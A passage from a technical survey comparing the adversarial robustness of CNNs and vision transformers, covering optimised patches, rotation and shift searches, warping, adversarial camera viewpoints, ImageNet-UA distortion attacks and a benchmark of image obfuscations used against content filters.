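| Lovisotto and colleagues | centre | 250 | 31.1 | 11.7 (DeiT-B) |
| Fu and colleagues | chosen by gradient or attention | 250 | 24.0 | 6.3 (DeiT-S) |
| Croce and Hein | best of 365 | about 42,000 | 1.2 | 0.0 (DeiT-S) |

The trend across the rows is steep, but it isn't due to the attack alone, because the ResNet-50s in the table are not all the same model and their clean accuracies differ by several points. The maps by Gu and colleagues suggest why searching over positions is so damaging to a CNN. No single position fooled their ResNet-50 on more than 48% of images, yet the greedy attack succeeded on nearly all of them, so the vulnerable position must vary from image to image. An attacker who can't search for it will often miss it, though the search is hardly necessary against a DeiT.

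These results don't show that the two networks are equally robust, because a test that leaves both with accuracy close to zero is too hard to separate them. A smaller patch might reveal a difference, but none of the four studies ran the full search over positions with one. Croce and Hein's result shows that neither an ordinary ResNet-50 nor an ordinary DeiT-S offers useful protection against an attacker who has the weights and can place a 16×16 patch anywhere.

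XCiT-S did best of the three. Of 1,000 images, 41 survived the attack, compared with 12 for ResNet-50. XCiT-S computes attention between channels, so it has no softmax over tokens for a patch to dominate, and it also contains convolutions. Croce and Hein take its result as evidence that transformers are not necessarily more vulnerable to patches than CNNs. The result also fits the idea that attention between tokens is the weak point in DeiT, but a lead of 3 percentage points provides little evidence when both models are so close to zero.

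### Does the patch have to line up with a token?

Most of these attacks place the patch exactly over one token. If they worked only with this alignment, a ViT would be easy to defend, for example by shifting each image a few pixels before classifying it.

Gu and colleagues tested whether optimised patches still worked after being moved. A patch optimised against DeiT-small had a fooling rate of 0.27% after a shift of one pixel. The rate was 8.4% after a shift of 16 pixels, which puts the patch exactly over the neighbouring token, and 4.3% after 32 pixels. On DeiT-tiny the figures were 2.5%, 29.2% and 18.2%. On ResNet-50 the rate was below 0.5% after every shift. With larger patches, 112 pixels a side, DeiT-small was fooled 5.3% of the time after a shift of 4 pixels and 34.5% after 16.

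This happens because a ViT multiplies each of a token's 768 colour values by a learned weight that depends on the value's place in the square. A shift of a whole token keeps every pixel in the same place within its square, so the token's vector changes only in the part that marks its position. After a shift of one pixel, every colour value is multiplied by the wrong weight, and the token no longer produces the vector that the attack was optimised to create.

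Gu and colleagues also optimised patches at random positions, where they usually overlap several tokens, rather than moving finished patches there. DeiT-small's fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still well above ResNet-50's 30.6%. Misalignment therefore weakens the attack even when the patch is optimised in place. A patch centred where four tokens meet controls only 64 pixels in each, the same number as Lovisotto and colleagues' 8×8 patch, which was much less effective than one covering a full token.

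With the stronger search, patches that straddle tokens lose their disadvantage. Croce and Hein found that aligned patches reached much higher loss values on DeiT-S than patches spread over four tokens, but both types left it with 0.0% accuracy. Against XCiT-S, the patches across four tokens were more effective, leaving 4.9% accuracy where aligned ones left 6.7%. ResNet-50, which has no token grid, kept under 2% with either. Shifting the image is therefore no defence against an attacker who knows about the shift and can optimise for it. A random shift could be a defence if the attacker has to choose a patch beforehand, though the attacker might then optimise over many shifts at once.

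### Why texture patches gave a different answer

Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 trained with the same augmentations were about equally robust to the Texture Patch Attack, at 47.7% and 48.6%. Gu and colleagues also matched the training recipe, but found that one optimised patch fooled the transformer twice as often as the convolutional network. Since both studies controlled for training, the difference between their results has to come mostly from the attacks.

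The first difference is what the attacker may put in the patch. A crop from a dictionary of textures can contain misleading evidence, such as fur or scales, but the attacker can't tune it to produce a key that attracts the other tokens' attention. In that respect it is closer to a corrupted token, which DeiT handles well, than to an optimised patch. Gu and colleagues' attack could set all 768 values in its patch freely, and it used the network's gradients to choose them.

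Area has the opposite effect, because a larger patch hides more of the object and leaves both networks with less information, however they process the patch itself. The texture attack could cover up to 10% of the image, or about 20 tokens, against half a percent for a single optimised patch. Optimising the pixels of four tokens was already enough to fool DeiT-small on every image and ResNet-50 on 87%, so optimising 10% of the image would leave no measurable difference between them.

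Lovisotto and colleagues compared attack strengths directly by running both gradient attacks and Patch-RS, a random search that needs only the network's scores. With the patch in the same corner, Patch-RS left accuracy at 70.8% for ResNet-50, 49.8% for ViT-B and 57.3% for DeiT-B. ResNet-50's lead was 21 points over ViT-B and 13.5 over DeiT-B, compared with 49 and 36 under the strongest gradient attack. Attacks without gradients, such as the texture attack, thus miss a good part of the transformers' weakness.

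A transformer's extra vulnerability therefore depends on whether the attacker can optimise the patch against that particular network. Without such access, neither architecture was clearly more vulnerable in the matched comparison.

### Later models and missing comparisons

The CNNs in the four studies were nearly all ResNets. Croce and Hein attacked a ConvNeXt, but only an adversarially trained one. A normally trained ConvNeXt would be a useful addition because it has a non-overlapping stem and other transformer features but no attention. If attention between tokens makes DeiT weak, this ConvNeXt should behave like a ResNet or a Mixer under one optimised patch.

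Newer work has added more transformers than CNNs to the models tested, and it tends to use less direct attacks. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports patch success rates of 0.71% on ViT-B/16 and 0.67% on Swin-Tiny, against 58.00% on SqueezeNet, a very small CNN. Adding random noise to the patched image raised the rates to as much as 5.70% for ViT-B/16 and 10.75% for Swin-Tiny, and above 75% for SqueezeNet. These results favour transformers, but the rate below 1% on ViT-B/16 is hard to reconcile with Lovisotto and colleagues' finding that a patch made for that architecture left it with almost no accuracy, unless the newer paper's patches were much weaker against the transformers than against SqueezeNet. SqueezeNet is also not representative of CNNs in general.

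Attack success also varies with pretraining. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of realistic patches, tested patches made for CNNs on several ViTs. Success rates ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%, with the highest on a ViT-B/16 trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Because the patches were made for CNNs, the results are weak evidence of which model would resist a patch made for it. Still, the spread of about 60 percentage points among ViTs is roughly twice the gap that Gu and colleagues measured between DeiT-small and ResNet-50.

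## Rotation, shift and warping attacks

Rotation and shift attacks change an object's position or angle in a photograph without adding misleading pixels. Experiments give only weak support to the idea that CNNs withstand these attacks better than ViTs, and few compare the two families directly. CNNs might be expected to do better because their filters respond in much the same way wherever the object is, while a ViT cuts every image along the same fixed grid.

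### Searching a grid of rotations and shifts

The attack that later comparisons use comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. It moves the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

where θ is the angle and a and b are the shifts in pixels. The program interpolates between neighbouring pixels and fills the empty areas with black.

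Engstrom and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with 76.0% clean accuracy on images 299 pixels wide, allowing rotations up to 30° and shifts up to 24 pixels. They searched for the worst combination in three ways. Two hundred gradient steps on the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts reduced accuracy to 63.1%. Taking the worst of ten random combinations reduced it to 47.8%, and trying all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts reduced it to 31.4%.

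The gradient search did worst because the loss has many separate peaks as a function of angle and shift, and the search stops at the first one it climbs. Gradient search does work reliably in Lp-bounded attacks. The grid search also needs only the network's outputs, not access to its weights.

Shifts and rotations lower accuracy even when they don't push part of the object out of the picture, so lost content doesn't explain the drop. A ResNet-50 trained on images with a black border, which kept everything in the frame, still fell from 73.6% to 15.4%. In the original setting without the border, rotation did more damage than shifting, with accuracy falling to 45.0% under rotations alone and 60.4% under shifts alone.

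### ResNets and ViTs under the same grid

Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran this attack on the released ResNets and ViTs they had compared across sizes and pretraining sets. They used the finer grid described earlier, which has 2,511 versions of each image and shifts from −16 to 16 pixels, a range as wide as the largest tokens in the study. Most of the networks took images 384 pixels wide, so the largest shift was about 4% of the width, compared with 8% in the original attack.

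Both ViTs and ResNets were vulnerable to spatial attacks. The ViTs with 16×16 tokens mostly kept their rank relative to ResNets of similar size. This surprised the researchers, because non-overlapping tokens might have made ViTs sensitive to shifts smaller than a token. The ViTs with 32×32 tokens lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets.

The group published these results as a chart without exact figures. They come from 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for an accuracy near 50%, so small differences in rank mean little. The ViTs and ResNets also came from different projects with different recipes. The comparison between token sizes is cleaner because it stays within one family. The 32-pixel ViTs were 3 to 5 points less accurate on clean images than the 16-pixel ViTs, but that doesn't account for their steeper drop under attack.

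### Why token size could matter

Suppose a ViT cuts a 224×224 image into 16×16-pixel patches, one per token, and an attacker shifts the image 16 pixels to the right. The rightmost column of patches drops out and a black column appears on the left. The other 13 columns, which hold 182 of the 196 tokens, keep their content but move one cell to the right. Self-attention doesn't depend on token order, so the prediction can change only because of the replaced column and the position vectors.

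If the attacker shifts the image by 8 pixels instead, each token holds the right half of its old left-hand neighbour and the left half of its own old content. This changes every token, and each colour value is multiplied by a different weight, as with the adversarial patches that stopped working after a one-pixel shift. With 32×32 tokens, a 16-pixel shift has the same effect.

*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) proved the general rule. If tokens are L pixels wide, their contents depend only on the remainder after dividing the shift by L, and the rest of the shift moves them along the grid. There are therefore L ways to cut an image in each direction, or L² in total, which is 256 for 16-pixel tokens and 1,024 for 32-pixel tokens.

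This rule doesn't fully explain the results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. Their shifts were 4 pixels apart, so among the 81 combinations without rotation, nine keep 16-pixel tokens intact and only one, the unshifted image, keeps 32-pixel tokens intact. The attacker therefore has many misaligned versions to choose from at either size. Models with larger tokens may do worse because they have four times as many alignments to learn from the same training images, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues didn't test this.

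Windowed attention adds a second grid to the patch grid. Swin's first-stage windows are 7 tokens wide and each token is 4 pixels wide, so a shift keeps each window's contents in a single window only if it is a multiple of 28 pixels. Windows in later stages cover larger areas, so the shift must be a multiple of a larger number.

### Strides break shift-invariance in CNNs too

When a convolution is applied at every position, shifting the image shifts the feature map. Most CNNs skip positions, and Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, trace their sensitivity to shifts to these strides. For example, a layer that keeps every second value of the row 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 returns 1, 1, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it returns 5, 5, 5.

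A ResNet halves its grid five times between the 224-pixel input and the final 7×7 map. Ignoring border effects, the final map is guaranteed to shift exactly with the input only for multiples of 32 pixels, a larger step than the 16-pixel patches of a ViT-B/16. Chaman and Dokmanić cite a finding by Azulay and Weiss that shifting an image by one pixel can change a CNN's prediction with a probability of 30%.

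Researchers usually measure robustness to shifts by consistency, the share of cases in which a network gives an image and its shifted copy the same label. Unlike robust accuracy, consistency counts matching labels even when they are wrong. It also uses random shifts, so a high score doesn't rule out that an attacker could find a shift that makes the network fail.

Blurring the feature map before discarding values helps, because it makes neighbouring values more alike. In a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the widest blur raised consistency from 80.39% to 87.88%. Blurring can't bring it to 100%, because the two sampled versions still differ slightly and the ReLU layers that follow amplify the differences.

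Chaman and Dokmanić instead choose which values to keep based on the image. Halving a map in both directions allows four possible selections. Their method computes all four and keeps the one with the largest L2 norm. Shifting the image only reorders the four, so the method keeps the same selection each time.

### Networks redesigned to ignore shifts

*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia and colleagues, 2023) examines each component of a ViT to see whether shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. Attention over all tokens, normalisation and the small two-layer networks have this property, but cutting the image into tokens, adding position vectors and limiting attention to windows or subsets of tokens break it.

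Their remedy finds the grid offset whose pixels have the largest norm and shifts the image so that this offset lines up with the corners of the tokens. It also replaces the position vectors with a small convolution that wraps around the edges of the image. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues choose the offset after computing the tokens, and similarly adapt the windows, token merging and relative positions.

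The table gives ImageNet results, in percent, before and after the redesigns. Twins combines attention within windows with attention to a subset of tokens, CvT adds convolutions to a transformer, and MViTv2 shrinks the token grid in stages.

| Network | Study | Clean accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Chaman and Dokmanić | 64.88 → 67.05 | 80.39 → 100 |
| ViT-S | Ding and colleagues | 75.52 → 76.37 | 86.61 → 100 |
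| ViT-B | Ding and colleagues | 73.85 → 74.62 | 85.60 → 100 |
| Twins-B | Ding and colleagues | 80.57 → 80.59 | 91.25 → 100 |
| Swin-T | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 78.50 → 79.35 | 86.68 → 99.98 |
| SwinV2-T | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 78.95 → 79.91 | 87.68 → 99.98 |
| CvT-13 | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 77.01 → 77.05 | 86.87 → 100 |
| MViTv2-T | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 77.36 → 77.46 | 90.03 → 100 |

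The ResNet-18 had the lowest consistency before its redesign, but it is also the smallest and least accurate network in the table, and Chaman and Dokmanić trained it without any shifted images. Its low consistency therefore isn't evidence that CNNs are more sensitive to shifts.

Ding and colleagues also measured worst-case accuracy by trying 30 shifts of up to 15 pixels on each of 2,000 images and keeping the most damaging one. Accuracy fell to 53.80% for ViT-S but was 76.20% for the redesigned version. When the same shift was applied to a whole batch of 64 images, the original ViT-S had an accuracy of 68.90%, so much of the damage comes from choosing the shift separately for each image. Twins-B fell from 80.57% to 62.40%. The original and redesigned versions of each network had the same hyperparameters and augmentation, so the average gain of 20 points is due to architecture.

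The guarantee behind these redesigns holds only for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. When a camera moves, new content enters the frame. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues tested ordinary shifts, the redesign raised ImageNet consistency by less than one point for every network (from 92.41% to 93.24% for Swin-T, for example). Part of the 20-point gain may therefore disappear under ordinary shifts, although random consistency is a milder test than the worst of 30 shifts. The redesigned transformers also processed 10% to 20% fewer images per second.

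The design changes do not help with rotation either. Under random affine transformations, which include rotation and stretching, ViT-S had 69.85% accuracy and its redesigned version had 69.54%.

### How much comes from training

Engstrom and colleagues trained one architecture, ResNet-50, in several ways, which isolates the effect of training. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, and the last three columns show results for the full grid search.

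| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, without random crops | 70.81 | 45.17 | 34.17 | 16.52 |
| Standard | 75.96 | 60.42 | 44.98 | 31.42 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 65.96 | 45.72 | 47.25 | 32.90 |
| Worst of 10 random rotations and shifts | 76.14 | 61.18 | 61.06 | 52.76 |

Accuracy under the full attack ranges from 16.5% to 52.8% with no change in architecture. Random crops, which nearly every training recipe includes, account for 15 points of that range. Training on random rotations and shifts added only 1.5 points to the standard result and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. Drawing ten random versions of each training image and training on the worst one added 21 points without lowering clean accuracy, though training took about six times as long.

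Training on L∞ attacks helped very little. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet's accuracy under the grid attack from 2.8% to 6.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.2%.

Shift invariance learned through augmentation may also fail on unfamiliar images. Chaman and Dokmanić trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images and measured 97.84% consistency, against 90.88% without such training. On images turned upside down, the shift-trained network's consistency dropped to 84.94%. The redesigned ResNet-18 was 100% consistent on both upright and upside-down images, because its invariance doesn't depend on the training images.

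Training recipes can therefore create large gaps between architecture families. DeiT's recipe includes RandAug, which rotates some training images, so a DeiT would have an advantage over a ResNet trained with the older recipe even if the two architectures were equally sensitive to rotation.

The closest comparison of CNNs and vision transformers under worst-case shifts combines results from two studies. Under shifts alone, the standard ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues dropped by 15.5 points, from 76.0% to 60.4%. The ViT-S of Ding and colleagues, with similar size and clean accuracy, dropped by 21.7 points, from 75.5% to 53.8%. The CNN may have an advantage, but the studies used different recipes, image sizes and sets of shifts, any of which could produce a gap of 6 points.

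None of these groups trained a ViT and a CNN the same way and then searched for the worst rotation or shift. The matched pairs of DeiT-small and ResNet-50 from the patch studies would suit such a test, which would take little compute. Testing all 2,511 versions in the grid for each of 1,000 images takes about 2.5 million classifications per network and no gradients.

### Warping the image

The displacements in a warping attack form a flow field, a pair of functions f and g over the image, and the warped image is

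x′(u, v) = x(u + f(u, v), v + g(u, v))

In a warping attack on a 224×224 image, the attacker chooses a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each pixel, which makes 100,352 numbers instead of the three that define a rotation and shift. A rotation is a special case of warping, and turning the image by 30° moves a pixel in the middle of an edge by about 58 pixels. Warping attacks normally allow only small displacements, but in any smooth pattern. Without a smoothness condition, the attacker could scramble neighbouring pixels into noise.

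Warping attacks limit pixel displacements in different ways. As Engstrom and colleagues describe it, the attack by Xiao and colleagues (2018) requires the displacements to be smooth across the whole image and optimises them to cause a misclassification. The Elastic attack from the ImageNet-UA benchmark caps the displacements at a set size and blurs the displacement field to make it smooth. There are too many displacements to try every combination, so these attacks rely on gradients from the target network or a substitute.

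Neither Bhojanapalli and colleagues nor the groups that built matched pairs optimised a warp against both ViTs and CNNs. They tested warping only through ImageNet-C, which includes a random elastic distortion but no search for the worst one. The results on small shifts give some reason to suspect that ViTs would suffer, since a warp of a few pixels, like a shift, moves colour values to the wrong weights within a token. But it also disturbs the strided layers of a CNN, and no matched experiment shows which effect is larger.

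### Adversarial camera viewpoints

Moving the camera around an object brings hidden sides into view, which no rotation, shift or warp of the original image can do. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a viewpoint by six numbers (three angles and three distances along the axes), each within fixed limits.

To search over viewpoints, the attacker needs images from positions where nobody took a photograph. ViewFool, an earlier attack by Dong and colleagues, gets them from a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a small network, trained on photographs of one object from many sides, that predicts the colour and density at any point in space, from which a program can render a new view. ViewFool then looks for a whole distribution of bad viewpoints p(v), by maximising

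E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λH(p)

where R(v) is the rendered image, E is the average over viewpoints drawn from p, and H is the entropy of p, which grows as the distribution spreads out. The entropy term keeps the search from collapsing onto a single viewpoint, which might fool the classifier only because of a flaw in the rendering. The attacker needs only the classifier's outputs, and estimates the direction of improvement from random samples.

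ViewFool uses a single Gaussian for p, so it can cover only one region of bad viewpoints, while the loss usually has several. GMVFool, from Ruan and colleagues, uses a mixture of Gaussians instead. Gradient search over rotations and shifts failed for a similar reason, because the loss there also has many separate peaks.

ImageNet-V+ is a test set of nearly 100,000 images built with GMVFool, ten times the size of the older ImageNet-V. Among 40 pretrained models tested on it, transformers did better than CNNs and larger models did better than smaller ones. The best, a ViT-H pretrained to fill in missing parts of images, reached only 29.37% accuracy.

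*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), which covers the same benchmark, states that the images were optimised against a ViT-B/16. That should have made them harder for transformers than for CNNs, so the choice of target can't explain the transformers' lead. Size and pretraining can explain it, since the models were released checkpoints and accuracy rose with size within each architecture. Because the images are fixed, the benchmark measures how well attacks on one ViT transfer to other networks, and a CNN's own worst viewpoints may be quite different.

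According to *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, models made robust to corruptions and pixel attacks through augmentation or adversarial training did poorly on these viewpoints. Ruan and colleagues report that training on adversarial viewpoints helped both ResNets and ViTs. They also found that a classifier trained against ViewFool's single Gaussian overfitted to that attack, so they trained against the mixture.

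## Optimised weather, colour and frequency distortions

Fog, snow and colour casts change pixels across the whole image without moving the objects in it. ImageNet-C contains random versions of such distortions, with one fog pattern per image, so a classifier's score is an average over patterns. An attacker can instead search for a pattern that causes an error, and needs only one for each image.

A model that is more accurate than another under random patterns can be less accurate under the worst ones. Suppose 5% of fog patterns fool model A on every image, while 20% fool model B on half of the images and none fool it on the rest. Under random fog, A scores 95% and B 90%. Against an attacker who always finds a bad pattern if one exists, A scores 0% and B 50%. The transformers' lead over ResNets on ImageNet-C, part of which remained under matched training, could therefore shrink or reverse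 when an attacker searches for the worst corruption settings.

### ImageNet-UA in 2019

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built ImageNet-UA, a set of attacks that developers should use only for testing. Real attackers invent new methods, so a defence that works only against the attacks it trained on is of limited use. The set has six attacks:

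- L1 changes pixels under a limit on the sum of the changes.
- Elastic warps the image with a smooth field of small displacements.
- JPEG changes the frequency values in which the JPEG format stores small blocks of an image.
- Fog changes the parameters of the diamond-square algorithm, which graphics programs use to draw random fog.
- Snow adjusts the brightness and direction of flakes at random places.
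- Gabor covers the image with striped noise and adjusts properties of the stripes, such as their orientation.

All six are differentiable, so the attacker can, for example, follow the gradient of the loss back through the fog generator to its settings, much as PGD follows it back to the pixels. Kang and colleagues ran 200 steps per image and aimed each attack at one randomly chosen wrong label. In their examples, the snowflakes became fainter during optimisation, but the resulting light snow caused more errors than heavy random snowfall.

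The score for one attack A against a model M is the Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, or UAR:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, ε_k, M) / Σ ATA(A, ε_k)

Both sums run over six strengths ε₁ to ε₆. Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that a ResNet-50 reached at that strength after training on the same attack. A score of 100 means the model does as well as a network trained on this attack.

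The six reference accuracies for fog are 85.8, 83.8, 79.0, 68.4, 67.9 and 64.7, which total 449.6. A hypothetical model that scores 60, 40, 20, 5, 2 and 1 totals 128, so its UAR is 100 × 128/449.6 = 28.5. The same six scores under the JPEG attack would give a UAR of 35.9, because the reference total is only 356.2. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a fog UAR of 15.8, which means an average accuracy of 11.8% across the six attack strengths.

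Every network in these experiments was a CNN. Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 ResNet-50 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and added some released ResNets, ResNeXts and a SqueezeNet. The 2019 scores therefore don't measure the robustness of ViTs, but they do show how much training can change the robustness of a fixed architecture. Averaged over the six attacks, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 14.0 and the best one trained on L2 attacks scored 50.7, with improvements on every attack except fog. With training on L∞ attacks, the average score peaked at 42.3 at a limit of 4 grey levels and fell to 31.8 at 32, although robustness to L∞ attacks kept rising for most of that range.

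Some gains came without any adversarial training. The AugMix augmentation, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, raised a released ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. Pretraining on about a billion images raised a large ResNeXt by less, from 13.4 to 19.0.

### Random and optimised settings on the same networks

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues reissued the paper under the same title, with 19 attacks and a list of models that included ViTs, Swins and ConvNeXts. Their new score, UA2, is the unweighted average of a model's accuracy under eight core attacks at medium strength. Four of the core attacks, JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor, come from the older set. The other four are new: Wood (overlaid rings like wood grain), Glitch (colour channels shifted inside horizontal bars), Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and Pixel (coarse blocks). Fog moved to a group of eleven extra attacks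 that don't count towards UA2. Human raters correctly classified 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones.

Kaufmann and colleagues published scores with both random and optimised settings for three released networks of similar size, between about 22 and 29 million parameters. The table shows average accuracy over the eight attacks, in percent, on 1,000 images. ConvNeXt-V2 is a later ConvNeXt with self-supervised pretraining (learning from images without labels) and a new normalisation layer. For the fourth column, the attacker optimised the settings against an adversarially trained Swin and then used the resulting images to attack the other networks.

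| Network | Clean | Random settings | Optimised against a Swin | Optimised against the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 56.4 | 37.0 | 13.2 |
| ViT-S/16 | 78.5 | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 82.1 | 74.7 | 65.3 | 12.2 |

The ViT leads the ResNet by 12.8 points with random settings but trails by 6.7 when the attacker optimises against each network. It keeps its lead when the attack comes from another model, so the ranking changes only when the attacker has the weights. Similarly, in the patch attacks, DeiT coped well with random corruption of its tokens but badly with pixels optimised against it.

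Results for individual attacks show how much optimisation matters. Random snow barely changed accuracy, leaving ResNet-50 at 74.8% and ViT-S at 78.6%, while optimised snow reduced them to 3.1% and 0.8%. Even random polygons cut ResNet-50 to 6.3%, but they left ViT-S at 47.7%. Optimised polygons reduced both models to below 5%, eliminating the ViT's 41-point lead.

These results also include the warping comparison that the rotation and shift studies lacked. Optimised warps reduced accuracy to 22.2% for ResNet-50, 23.2% for ConvNeXt-V2-T and 8.2% for ViT-S, though the ViT had done better than the ResNet under random warps. That fits the suspicion that small pixel movements within a token hurt a ViT badly.

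The three networks come from different projects with different training recipes, so the table can't show whether attention caused the reversal. The settings also seem milder than in the main results, where ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 1.6%.

The networks below are all ResNet-50s and differ only in their training. The ImageNet-C column gives mean corruption error, where lower is better.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C (error) | Random settings (%) | UA2 (%) |
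|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| L2 adversarial training | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

The two adversarially trained networks perform worst on ImageNet-C and under random distortion settings, but best when the settings are optimised. The three augmentations rank in exactly the opposite order on ImageNet-C and UA2. A model's ImageNet-C score is therefore a poor guide to its performance against optimised distortions, even among models with the same architecture.

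### Scores of larger ViTs and CNNs

The next table shows Kaufmann and colleagues' main results for ten models. UA2 is the average over all eight attacks, five of which are in the table. Models marked "L∞" or "L2" had adversarial training. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Snow | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 14.2 | 29.9 |
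| ConvNeXt-V2-L, extra data | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-H | 86.3 | 17.7 | 0.0 | 42.5 | 24.3 | 0.7 | 22.2 |
| Swin-B | 85.3 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 17.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| ViT-B/16, L∞ | 76.8 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 8.1 | 27.1 | 19.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, L∞ | 76.1 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 2.5 | 30.2 | 12.8 |
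| ResNet-50, L∞ | 54.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 15.6 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50, L2 | 56.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 15.4 | 2.5 |

DINOv2, a ViT, leads the table by 8.5 points. But it had self-supervised pretraining on a very large scale, and the table has no CNN with the same pretraining, so the lead may not come from the transformer architecture.

ConvNeXts better show the effects of pretraining and size, because Kaufmann and colleagues tested V1 and V2 at the same three sizes. UA2 was 5.1% for V1 and 9.8% for V2 at 28 million parameters, 9.7% and 14.9% at 89 million, and 10.6% and 19.1% at 198 million. Making V1 seven times larger added 5.5 points, about as much as switching to V2 at either of the two smaller sizes. V2 changes both the pretraining and the normalisation layer, so its gains of 4.7 to 8.5 points can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

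More labelled data seems to have helped little. The ConvNeXt-V2-L with ImageNet-22K pretraining has 19.2%, and the 198-million-parameter V2, which is probably the same network without the extra images, has 19.1%. The huge version is no better than the large one.

Swin-B, at 15.2%, beats the original ConvNeXt of about the same size by 5.5 points and roughly ties with ConvNeXt V2. The Swin-B label mentions only ImageNet-1k, but the model's clean accuracy of 85.3% is close to the 84.7% that Pinto and colleagues measured for a Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so it may have had extra training data too.

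The training recipe also makes a large difference at the bottom of the table. CutMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 1.6% to 6.1% and quadrupled its accuracy under warping. Without adversarial training, however, no ResNet-50 comes near the large modern networks. Even the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores below an ordinary Swin-B, and its clean accuracy is 29 points lower.

The two adversarially trained networks with modern designs, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, are the most closely matched pair. They are about equal in size, clean accuracy and accuracy under L∞ attacks (57.1% and 58.0%). The ViT leads by 3.5 points on UA2, with about half of that lead coming from the JPEG attack, but ConvNeXt does better against snow. Kaufmann and colleagues list ConvNeXt's training perturbation limit as 4/255 in one place and 8/255 in another, so the two networks may not have been trained against equally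 strong attacks.

All the UA2 scores depend on plain PGD, which may overstate DINOv2's robustness. Under an L∞ limit of 4/255, DINOv2 ViT-L kept 15.3% accuracy against PGD, but only 0.8% against APGD and 0.0% when a targeted version was added. The same change of attack lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Nobody has published the equivalent check for DINOv2 on fog, wood grain or polygons, so its UA2 score of 27.7% and its lead over the ConvNeXts could also be too high.

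### Obfuscations like those that content filters face

Someone trying to get a banned image past a platform's filter can make obvious edits, as long as people can still see what the picture shows. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) presents 22 such edits, modelled on ones that attackers had used against Google's filters. Developers may train on 19 of them. The other three, reserved for testing, are a coloured pattern over a greyscale copy of the image, triangles of reduced contrast, and the image pasted in perspective into another photograph, for instance onto a phone screen.

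A model gets credit for an image only if it classifies all three test versions correctly. A model that classified each version correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would score only about 61% (0.85³). To keep heavily edited images recognisable, Stimberg and colleagues merged 207 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and clock, and gave each broad class equal weight.

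The best of 38 released models was ViT-B/8, which uses 8-pixel tokens, at about 62%. Larger models did better within each family, and ViTs and ConvNeXts did better than BiTs and older ResNets. Stimberg and colleagues offered two explanations: ViT and ConvNeXt share a non-overlapping stem, and most of those models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

Their own experiments suggest that pretraining explains at most part of the lead. ImageNet-21k improved the BiTs on all 22 edits, but its effect on ConvNeXt-B was mixed, with no gain on two of the three test edits. A ViT-B/16 that the group trained did well on the test edits with or without the extra data. The training recipe is another possible explanation, since this ViT was trained with Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment. When the group added augmentations to an ordinary ResNet-50 one at a time, Mixup gave by far the largest gain in worst-case accuracy.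 They didn't report a ResNet-50 trained with the ViT's whole recipe, so it is unknown how much of the lead comes from the stem or attention.

Other results are also evidence against a simple ranking of model families. The largest ConvNeXt beat the largest ViT on 8 of the 22 edits, by as much as 8.7 points on one that shrinks the image and pastes it onto a photograph. The set may also be slightly unfair to one kind of CNN, because Stimberg and colleagues tuned each edit's strength by looking for the settings that hurt a large BiT most while people could still recognise the image.

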